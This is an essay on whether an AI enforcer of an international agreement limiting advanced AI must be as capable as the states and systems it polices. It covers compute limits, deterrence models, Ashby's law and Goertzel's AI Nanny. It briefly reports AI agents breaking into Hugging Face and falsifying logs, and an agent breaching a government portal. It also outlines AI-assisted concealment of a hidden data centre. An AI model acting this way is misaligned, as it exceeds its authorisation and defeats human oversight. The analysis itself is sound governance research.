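# Whether an AI enforcer must be more capable than the systems and states it polices

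## What enforcing limits on AI involves

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would commit states not to build, or not to release, AI systems above some level of danger. No such agreement exists, but there are detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the advance of dangerous capabilities while leaving today's safe applications in use. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual work. The proposal is meant to prevent instability between states, misuse by malicious people, and human extinction caused by a system with the wrong aims.

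A state that agrees to limit its AI gives up an advantage, and gets nothing in return if a rival cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that governments may refuse to limit their AI unless they can check that others are doing the same. Checking alone does not stop cheating, so someone also needs the means and authority to act on the findings. In arms control, human inspectors, intelligence services and governments do this work. Some writers expect AI to take over part or all of it, because cheats would have AI to help them hide breaches. An AI enforcer is an AI system that has authority from the parties to detect breaches of an agreement, judge them or act against them.

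If an enforcer must be at least as capable as the strongest violator (the parity claim), the parties would have to build and trust the very kind of system they had agreed that nobody should have. Whether the parity claim holds depends a good deal on what the enforcer is there to do, since "enforcement" covers several different jobs.

### What a training limit counts

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous an AI system is. Many proposals therefore limit compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a system, because it can be counted. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers using large amounts of data until the system performs well. This work is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers of the most capable systems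 spread these operations over thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, in large data centres.

A training limit caps the total floating-point operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train one system. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs up to about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand H100s running for 100 days would do about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Because states own many kinds of chip, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100.

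The ceiling is a proxy for danger and can be a poor one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* partly because they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support a better rule. Baker and colleagues similarly note that proof that a developer stayed below some number of operations does not show whether staying below it keeps anyone safe.

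### Five steps and a hidden data centre

Suppose the parties to an agreement have limited training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and declared all their data centres to one another. One of them, a major state, then starts a hidden project, meaning AI development outside the agreement's monitoring. It secretly builds another data centre and trains a system there on 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which uses about three and a half times the permitted compute. The state uses the best of its permitted AI to conceal the project by forging purchase records for the chips, making the site's power use resemble a factory's, and searching officials' messages for careless remarks.

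Enforcement against it takes five steps: a rule, detection of the breach, attribution to a party, judgement, and response.

The rule has to be exact enough that a breach is clear. A FLOP ceiling can be disputed if it doesn't specify whether further training of an old, permitted system counts towards the total, or how to treat two runs just under the limit whose results the state later merges. The duty to declare data centres is simpler, and the state in the example has broken that as well. An enforcer that found the undeclared data centre would have a breach to act on without learning what ran inside.

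Most of the technical literature focuses on detection. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared computing is what its owner claims from checking that no undeclared computing exists. Finding the hidden data centre is the harder part of the second task, because monitoring devices on declared chips record nothing about an undeclared building. Other evidence might expose the state, such as chips that left a factory and were never accounted for, or an engineer who reveals the project. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret sites, which they think may be hard to find.

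The enforcer must then establish who is responsible. Although the building stands on the state's own territory, its government could blame a private company, or a contractor who rented the machines to foreigners. It could also claim that its permitted AI had begun the training run unasked, which is no longer an absurd excuse after the events of 2026, described below. Each explanation implicates a different culprit and calls for a different remedy.

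Judgement means deciding whether the evidence is good enough and how grave the breach is. The chips might have been running weather models, for example. An enforcer that accuses too readily will punish the innocent and wreck the agreement, while one that waits for certainty will usually act too late. Baker and colleagues mention an approach from nuclear non-proliferation, in which the parties treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach or define it as a breach in itself. If a state turns inspectors away, the enforcer can then base its judgement on that refusal. This helps less if the state removes the chips and then lets the inspectors in.

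Response is any action that stops the project or punishes the state for it. The other parties could publish what they know, cut off the state's supply of chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the site or, in the extreme case, use force. They also have limited time to act. If they find the site on day 90, they have ten days left to prevent the forbidden system. After day 100, the system exists as a file of numbers that fits on a few disks, so destroying the building no longer destroys it.

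Detecting a violation and responding to it can require very different capabilities. A clerk comparing shipping records might find the missing chips but could not force a nuclear-armed government to return them. A coalition with overwhelming force would still need someone to locate the chips before it could act.

### Who breaks the limit

The violator in the example is a state, but it could also be a company or an AI system acting without authorisation. The five steps differ for each.

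AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already broken limits, though not yet limits set by a treaty. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An AI system can't sign agreements or pay fines, so an enforcer has to trace a violation to whoever operated the system. The operator can usually switch the system off, but noticing the violation in time is harder.

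A government can respond to a company fairly easily because it has courts, licences and police, but it may be weaker at judging when and how to respond. In June 2026 the US government in effect took two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Rasser (2026) reconstructs the episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to provide either model to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. By Anthropic's account, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser objects that the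 United States has no standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies. The government had ample power to respond without a more capable AI, but it lacked a settled rule and a procedure for judging the risk.

No court or police force has that kind of authority over a major state. Such a state can order its security services to protect the secret and can punish anyone who leaks it. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat because they assume that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future. A state violator may also work through its companies and will certainly use AI, so it involves the other kinds of violator too. The hidden project involves two AI systems, the permitted one that conceals it and the forbidden one still in training. In a claim that the enforcer must match "the violator", the term could mean either system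 or the state as a whole.

### How much an AI enforcer might do

An AI enforcer could have more or less authority. With the least, it would only monitor satellite images, chip sales and electricity data, flag possible hidden data centres, and leave the rest to people. With more authority, it would also weigh the evidence and decide whether a state had broken the agreement, while governments chose the response. With the most, it would act on its own findings, for instance by disabling chips remotely or breaking into a data centre's network to ruin a training run.

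Scher and Thiergart discuss something close to the monitoring version. An AI system that both sides trust would examine a state's model and report the result without leaking the model's secrets. They note that this needs favourable developments in AI technology. They also consider designing AI systems in general to refuse to violate international agreements. Such systems would not be enforcers, but in the example, the state's permitted AI would refuse to forge the purchase records. Scher and Thiergart think this design is probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of substantial effort, and possibly extremely difficult for future ones.

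The line between monitoring and judging is easier to draw on paper than to keep. If officials have an hour to decide and no means of checking the machine's reasoning, its alarm is the verdict in all but name. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, sees the same danger in military command. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* he warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

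### The position in late 2026

No AI system holds authority to enforce an agreement of this kind. The published proposals rely on human inspectors and on monitoring chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three are technical (security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspecting whole laboratories. It proposes that the United States slow its own development and offer China a reciprocal audit.

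Large-scale inspection has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The technology for verifying limits on AI is much less ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first. Baker and colleagues (2025) thought that checks relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around hardware-based checks until these were much further developed.

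Within the United States, the rules are mostly promises. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is voluntary and non-binding, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complains. From the opposite political direction, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no agency is responsible for assessing whether the companies keep such commitments, and that no threshold defines a failure to keep them. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on the subject, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate. So there is a rule of sorts and a threatened response, but very little in place to establish whether a company has broken the rule. Binding law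 faces a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after their large gains in the November midterm elections.

China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments then announced a standing dialogue, a further exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in parallel statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China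 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Such a channel could help with runaway agents, which neither government wants, but it would do little about a hidden data centre, because the state responsible for reporting it would be the one hiding it.

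Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described a firmer understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that held, it would rule out an AI enforcer that orders strikes by itself, though not one that only monitors or judges. But VOA noted that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear from coverage of the summit whether the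 separate exchange promised for November took place.

There is some pressure for more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He would need both the United States and China. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

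## What "as capable as the violator" can mean

The claim that an enforcer must be as capable as the violator is incomplete unless it specifies which capabilities must match. A state with a hidden data centre has AI, engineers, an army and territory, and an enforcer might match one of these while falling far short on the rest. The claim therefore has at least four readings, some much more plausible than others.

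### Four senses of the phrase

The most demanding reading is that the enforcer must match the violator in general capability, meaning skill across most intellectual tasks, including ones that a system's developers never had in mind. If the forbidden system can do research, write software, win over officials and plan a military campaign, the enforcer must be able to do all of that equally well, even if its only job is to look for undeclared buildings.

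On a narrower reading, the enforcer needs to match the violator's skill at the contested task, where each side tries to beat the other. In detection, one side usually hides and the other searches. In response, one side often attacks and the other defends. Their skills are equal if each would do about as well in the other's role as the other does. Equal skill doesn't give them even odds, because the task can favour one side. Someone hiding a data centre has to conceal the chips, the power supply, the heat and the staff, while a searcher may need to detect only one of these.

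Equal material power means equal resources: computing hardware, money, weapons, territory, and people who follow orders. The last reading also counts the enforcer's allies and its legal access, meaning its right to enter buildings, demand records and question staff. An AI enforcer with modest skills and no resources of its own could be as capable as the violator in this sense if enough governments supported it.

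An enforcer can be capable in one of these senses without being capable in the others. A smoke detector has no general capability and no strength. It works because a fire gives off smoke however clever the arsonist is, and because the people who hear the alarm can call the fire brigade. It fails if the arsonist covers it with a plastic bag, so a device this simple needs to be out of reach or have someone who checks on it.

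A tax auditor may be as intelligent as a multinational company's accountants, but the company has more people and pays them better, so they might well outwit the auditor. However, the auditor can demand the company's books and compare them with what banks, customers and foreign tax offices report. To deceive the auditor, the accountants then have to invent figures that agree with records they don't control. Without legal access to these records, the auditor would learn very little.

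Great skill at one task doesn't help an enforcer when the violator picks another. A chess engine that could beat any burglar at chess still couldn't guard a bank. This explains much of the appeal of general capability to people who can't predict what a violator will try. But general capability doesn't guarantee the particular skill an enforcer needs, just as a brilliant physicist may make a poor store detective.

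### When a breach does not pay

An enforcer can fail to stop some breaches and still deter them, provided that it makes a breach a bad bet. Let G be what a state gains from a breach that nobody stops, L what it loses if someone does stop it, and p the chance of that happening. Both G and L count from the state's position if it keeps the agreement. On average the breach is worth (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when

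p > G / (G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 50, the threshold is 100/150, so a breach isn't worthwhile once the chance of being stopped exceeds 67 per cent. If L rises to 900, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. A larger gain raises it again. With L still at 900, the threshold is about 91 per cent for a gain of 9,000 and 99.9 per cent for a gain of 900,000. It approaches 100 per cent as G grows without limit.

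Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties, and a simpler version for ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger gains nothing on average from dodging the fare once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost 3 euros and the fine were 60, checking one journey in twenty would be enough. The inspectors need only recognise a valid ticket, because the transport company collects the fine. But they still have to outwit habitual fare dodgers, who often spot them before a check begins. Avenhaus gives this as one reason why the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost.

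Each side's capability affects the condition only through p, G and L. A violator with better AI may hide better, which lowers p, and may also have more to gain. Drafters of an agreement can reduce the gain directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI chips with built-in restrictions, compares types of agreement by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race. If one side has secretly learned to get round the restrictions, the other may need longer to free its own chips, and the defector can use that time to build a lead.

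In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a pause between two AI powers, one of them six months behind the other. Each country values a shared pause at 2.5, a secret advance that goes unanswered at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If a country's secret advance is caught in time, it falls back to the open race. The gain from cheating successfully (G) is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is about 32 per cent. Gan chose these values for illustration, so we can infer little about any real pair of countries from that threshold. The example does show that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain.

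As Gan points out, the same figure means that a state that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterrence depends on a government's calculations, so it gives poor protection against a government that miscalculates or is desperate. If the forbidden system might kill everyone, the other parties would want breaches to fail, even if deterrence already made them irrational to attempt. In Gan's model, bringing the success rate down to 5 per cent takes nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, which is about four and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

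Deterrence also depends heavily on whether the violator keeps what it gained. In the economic model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, a convicted offender keeps the proceeds but receives a penalty. The hidden project could end that way if inspectors arrive after training has finished, because the other parties can then only penalise the state. If the gain is worth 100, a penalty of 50 does not deter the violation even when conviction is certain, but a penalty of 900 does once the chance of conviction exceeds one in nine.

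The condition also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 900 as equivalent to a 90 per cent chance of losing 100, but a government that prefers risk would be deterred less by the first. Becker notes a common belief among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of punishment. In his model, that belief implies that offenders prefer risk. A government bold enough to start a hidden project could well prefer risk too, in which case threatening heavier penalties would make up for weak enforcement less than the condition implies.

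False alarms raise the threshold, because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's version, an innocent state's expected loss from a false alarm is added to G in the numerator. With G = 100 and L = 900 as before, if an innocent state has a 20 per cent chance of a false accusation that would make it lose 500, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. An enforcer that catches more violators by accusing more readily may therefore deter fewer states from violating.

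### Detection multiplied by response

To stop a breach, the enforcer has to detect it in time and the response has to work, so the chance of stopping it, p, is the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance that the response then works. If these are 90 and 50 per cent, p is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is well above a threshold of 10 per cent but below one of 67 per cent. Better detection alone can't raise p to 67 per cent, because even a perfect detector would raise it only to 50 per cent. Raising the chance of an effective response from 50 to 75 per cent would be just enough, bringing p to 67.5 per cent.

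The four senses of capability affect different parts of this product. Skill at hiding and finding affects detection, and legal access can improve detection without any gain in skill. Material power and allies mainly affect the response, although a response by cyberattack also depends on relative skill. General capability raises p only if it makes the enforcer better at finding violators or stopping them. If the response works half the time, p can't exceed 50 per cent, even if the enforcer is far more intelligent than any violator.

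The enforcer must also detect a breach early enough to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models inspections with a "critical time", the longest a breach can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. In Gan's model, this time shrinks because compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later takes less time to catch up with the leader. The leader has 12 months to react to a breach that begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after one year, and 5.7 months if it begins after two. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even if neither country's AI had improved.

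An enforcer must also be willing to use its power, which none of the four senses of "capable" covers. In Gan's model, a country that discovers the other's breach can resume its own AI development or keep waiting. Resuming recovers strategic value of 1.2, which exceeds the 0.8 in expense and added risk, so the threat to resume is credible. If the expense and risk exceeded the value recovered, the violator could ignore the threat, however strong the other country was.

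### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The closest thing to a formal version of the parity claim is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and variety is the number of distinct states or moves available to something. A regulator, such as a thermostat, is meant to keep some outcome acceptable despite disturbances. In enforcement, the disturbances are the different ways to break the limit, and the acceptable outcome is that the breach stops.

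Ashby explains regulation as a game with a table of outcomes. The disturber picks a row, the regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. The table below relabels his first example for enforcement and adds a column, "cut the power". The regulator wants outcome *a*, a stopped breach.

| Violator's move | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Cut the power |
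|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach 1 | b | a | c | a |
| Breach 2 | a | c | b | a |
| Breach 3 | c | b | a | a |

With the three numbered responses, the regulator always wins. It meets breach 1 with response 2, breach 2 with response 1, and breach 3 with response 3. Without response 3 or a power switch, it can't stop breach 3.

The general proof assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, one response to different disturbances always yields different outcomes. If the disturber has r moves and the regulator has c, the regulator then can't bring the number of different outcomes below r/c. With variety expressed in logarithms, this becomes

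V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>,

where V<sub>O</sub> is the variety of the outcomes, V<sub>D</sub> that of the disturbances and V<sub>R</sub> that of the responses. Holding the outcome constant means a V<sub>O</sub> of zero, so the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Under the same assumption each response can stop only one kind of breach. If a violator has 1,000 ways to cheat and the enforcer has ten responses, at least 990 of those ways will work.

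*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes Ashby's law of requisite variety among results that bear on the control of advanced AI. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) holds that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. This is close to the claim that an enforcer must be as generally capable as the violator, but Ashby's proof doesn't establish it. He compares the number of responses with the number of disturbances, regardless of how much intelligence lies behind either. The 2014 paper gives the example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. The robot has to tell four situations apart, but it doesn't have to be as complex as the machine that made the screws.

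It is easy to read too much into a related result, the good regulator theorem, in the same way. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a version in which every effective regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. An enforcer that has to stop just over 10 per cent of breaches can be far from optimal.

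Raw ability can also overstate a regulator's variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still leave the house cold if its settings never allow full power. Similarly, an AI enforcer might think of many ways to stop a hidden project but have a mandate only to report it, which leaves the useful variety with the governments that read the report. Ashby made a similar point about dictators when he calculated that Hitler's own control over Germany amounted to "1 man-power"; whatever else happened on his orders took other people's capacities.

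Cutting the power breaks the assumption behind the law. In the last column of the table, one response ends all three breaches, so the same outcome appears three times. Ashby extends the law to such cases. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the inequality becomes

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − log k − V<sub>R</sub>.

When one response has the same result against every disturbance, log k equals V<sub>D</sub>, and the inequality no longer rules anything out. A violator might know a thousand ways to train a forbidden system, but all of them need electricity, so an enforcer that can cut the power needn't know which one the violator chose. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must watch and answer every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell blocks blows and bites alike. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page from the Principia Cybernetica project, calls this blocking "buffering" and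 subtracts it from the variety the regulator must match.

Even if someone can cut the power to the hidden data centre, they must do it before training ends. In Ashby's basic game, the regulator has to act before the outcome is settled, as a mouse must reach its hole before the cat's claws strike.

The parties will also want compliant data centres to keep running. If one of 1,000 sites is in breach, the enforcer needs a separate switch for each and has to know which one to use, so Ashby's law applies in full to that choice. The enforcer's options then have to match the number of sites where a breach might be happening, no matter how many tricks a violator can invent inside them. Inspectors can count declared sites but not hidden ones, which the enforcer still needs skill or an informant to find.

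## The argument that the enforcer must match the strongest violator

Ashby's law doesn't show that an enforcer must be as capable as the violator, so the parity claim needs an argument of its own. A reasonable one has four premises:

1. The agreement must bind its strongest party.
2. If that party cheats, it will use its best AI to hide the breach and resist the response.
3. An enforcer with less capable AI will lose that contest.
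4. No advantage of position will make up the difference.

An advantage of position is anything other than its own ability that helps the enforcer, such as a right to enter buildings, control over the supply of chips, or the chance to act first. If all four premises are true, a weaker enforcer fails against the party that matters most.

The argument also has to use "capable" in one sense throughout. An enforcer that keeps losing needs more skill at the contested task, and it needs general capability only if it can't get that skill without it.

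### Testing the premises

Other states would have little reason to sign a limit that bound everyone except the leader. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

But the leader might want the limit and comply willingly. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that heads of government who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. An enforcer would then only have to catch weaker parties, and could borrow the leader's AI to do it. The text still calls for real monitoring, because some governments might be unconvinced and reckless.

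Rivals are unlikely to rely on the leader's sincerity anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI. If each country polices the other with its own systems, China has to catch a violator whose AI is about half a year ahead. Lending China the best American system would nominally close the gap, but the Americans would know that system's weaknesses better than anyone. So an agreement between rivals does have to bind the strongest party, and the weaker party faces the difficulty that the parity claim describes.

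It is less certain that a violator would use its best AI. A government may hesitate to trust its most capable system with a state secret. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Agents that behaved like this while hiding a data centre could easily draw attention to it. If developers had also trained their systems to refuse to violate treaties, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, the best AI might not help. But a state with its own AI industry could retrain a copy to comply. The other parties can't count on that state being timid, so they should expect it to use the best AI it dares to use.

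A weaker enforcer can still win some of the time, and how often depends on the size of the gap. In chess, a player can expect to score about 36 per cent against an opponent rated 100 points higher, and about 9 per cent against one rated 400 points higher. An enforcer that stopped 36 per cent of breaches would exceed the 32 per cent that deters cheating in Gan's example, but one that stopped 9 per cent would not.

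Neither rate would be good enough if a single successful breach could be catastrophic. A gap in AI capability may also grow quickly. Experiments can partly answer whether weaker systems can reliably check stronger ones, and the next section covers the evidence.

The premise about position is the easiest to attack, since one lasting advantage would refute it. Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process. Even a very capable AI needs manufactured chips. Access can matter as much as control over supply. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR has since published a finding that Anthropic's models were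 improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR has no AI of its own to match Anthropic's, but it had the company's consent, which a hidden project would not give.

A defender of the parity claim can reply that the enforcer's advantages of position do not last. A state can expel inspectors, and better AI might find ways to train a dangerous system with fewer chips or help build a secret supply of them. On this view, the enforcer can be weaker than the strongest violator for a while but must match it once those advantages are gone. This version of the argument is more plausible, but it depends heavily on when that happens.

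### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An enforcer far more capable than anyone it polices would satisfy the parity claim. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed building one to delay the Singularity, a runaway advance of technology driven by machines much more intelligent than people. He wanted to give humanity time to work out what kind of Singularity it wanted and how to bring it about safely.

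The Nanny would be "mildly" superhuman, by which Goertzel means roughly as far above people as people are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to surveillance systems worldwide, robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. Its designers would give it an explicit set of goals, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best serve those goals.

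Several of those goals restrain the Nanny itself. It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and would stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Until then, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would act as a police force by preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do the rest.

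Goertzel's case for building it rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
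5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He calls the first four likely but uncertain, and the fifth a value judgement. None of them is the claim that an enforcer must match the strongest violator. The second and third support a different claim, that people will need AI to help them police technology, which could be true even if quite modest AI were enough.

Goertzel limits the Nanny's term to 200 years because he wants to avoid a permanent restraint, but he admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever, which is hard to reconcile with his fifth premise.

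Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the claim that a Nanny would be much easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the proposal, they argued that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays reliably good for people. Goertzel argues that the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, and that the Nanny wouldn't do this. But someone would still have to state the right goals, which he concedes is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He also concedes that the Nanny might even misinterpret its instruction to listen when people say it has misinterpreted something.

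To install the Nanny, either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today, or one party would have to impose it on everyone else. Goertzel finds both routes conceivable, but only the first would produce an AI enforcer authorized by the parties.

He also considers how the Nanny could recognise and stop a new technology more intelligent than itself. He replies that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison assumes that people trying to build a rival have only their own intelligence, so it doesn't cover people who already have an AI as strong, or nearly as strong, as the Nanny. A reader's comment under the article raised this problem, predicting that several human-level systems would emerge at about the same time and that the Nanny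 wouldn't necessarily be the most powerful.

Such a rival would be especially dangerous because the Nanny strongly resists raising its own intelligence quickly, and so might be unable to catch up with a system that had no such restraint. Goertzel comes close to admitting this when he discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. He thinks the argument applies to AIs competing with rivals of roughly equal strength, so it wouldn't apply to the Nanny unless someone got past its defences and built a competitor. The Nanny's superiority therefore depends on its catching every attempt to build one.

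### Many enforcers instead of one

A second approach allows for rivals of similar strength and relies on many AI developers, instead of a single machine, to do the policing. The hope is that cautious developers, who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, will together always have enough power to stop incautious ones from releasing dangerous systems, or at least to prevent a catastrophe if one is released.

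The cautious developers would use their own AI for much of this work. It could look for dangerous projects around the world and, with government backing, interfere with them. Developers could let one another's AI check their projects for signs of danger, ideally without revealing trade secrets. Widely used safe AI would also make it harder for a dangerous system to cause trouble, by finding and fixing the security holes that system would exploit and by competing with it for money and allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

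This version of the parity claim is for a world without an effective limit, and it applies to the cautious developers as a group. An incautious developer could own the best single system and still be outmatched by the cautious developers combined. But if the cautious developers stopped work altogether while the others carried on, they would eventually lose that advantage. So they have to stay ahead without moving so fast that they cause the catastrophe themselves.

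Each developer also has to decide whether it is one of the cautious ones, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it is. In an emergency, it might release a system it knows is risky because it expects a competitor's to be worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which hopes to lead the industry and raise its safety standards. He argues that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence for this purpose, it induces others to race too. Policing by the leaders could therefore speed up the development it was meant to control.

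### Acting before the forbidden system exists

A forbidden AI system can't help hide its own construction, because it doesn't exist yet. A state building one in a hidden data centre has to conceal the work with permitted AI, which the enforcer can use too. If the enforcer acts before the system is finished, it only has to beat what the violator already has, so it doesn't need to build a forbidden system to prevent one.

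The enforcer may face a system over the agreement's limit well before the 100 days of training end. At a steady rate, the hidden site passes the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on about day 29. The state could then take some chips off the training run and use the unfinished system to help with concealment. The advantage would probably be small at first, because the system would be only slightly over the limit and its training incomplete. Still, the enforcer's best opportunities come earlier, while the state is buying chips and constructing the building.

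But if the enforcer misses one project and training finishes, the violator has the forbidden system while the enforcer still has only permitted AI. The violator can use the new system to hide its next project better than it hid the first, and to resist whatever the other parties do. The argument that the enforcer must match the strongest violator then applies again, with a much stronger violator.

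The enforcer therefore needs a very good record. Suppose it stops 95 per cent of hidden projects in time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops all of the first ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If it stops 99 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Over Goertzel's 200 years, with one attempt every decade, even an enforcer that stops 99 per cent has only an 82 per cent chance of stopping them all. Deterrence helps a good deal because it reduces the number of attempts.

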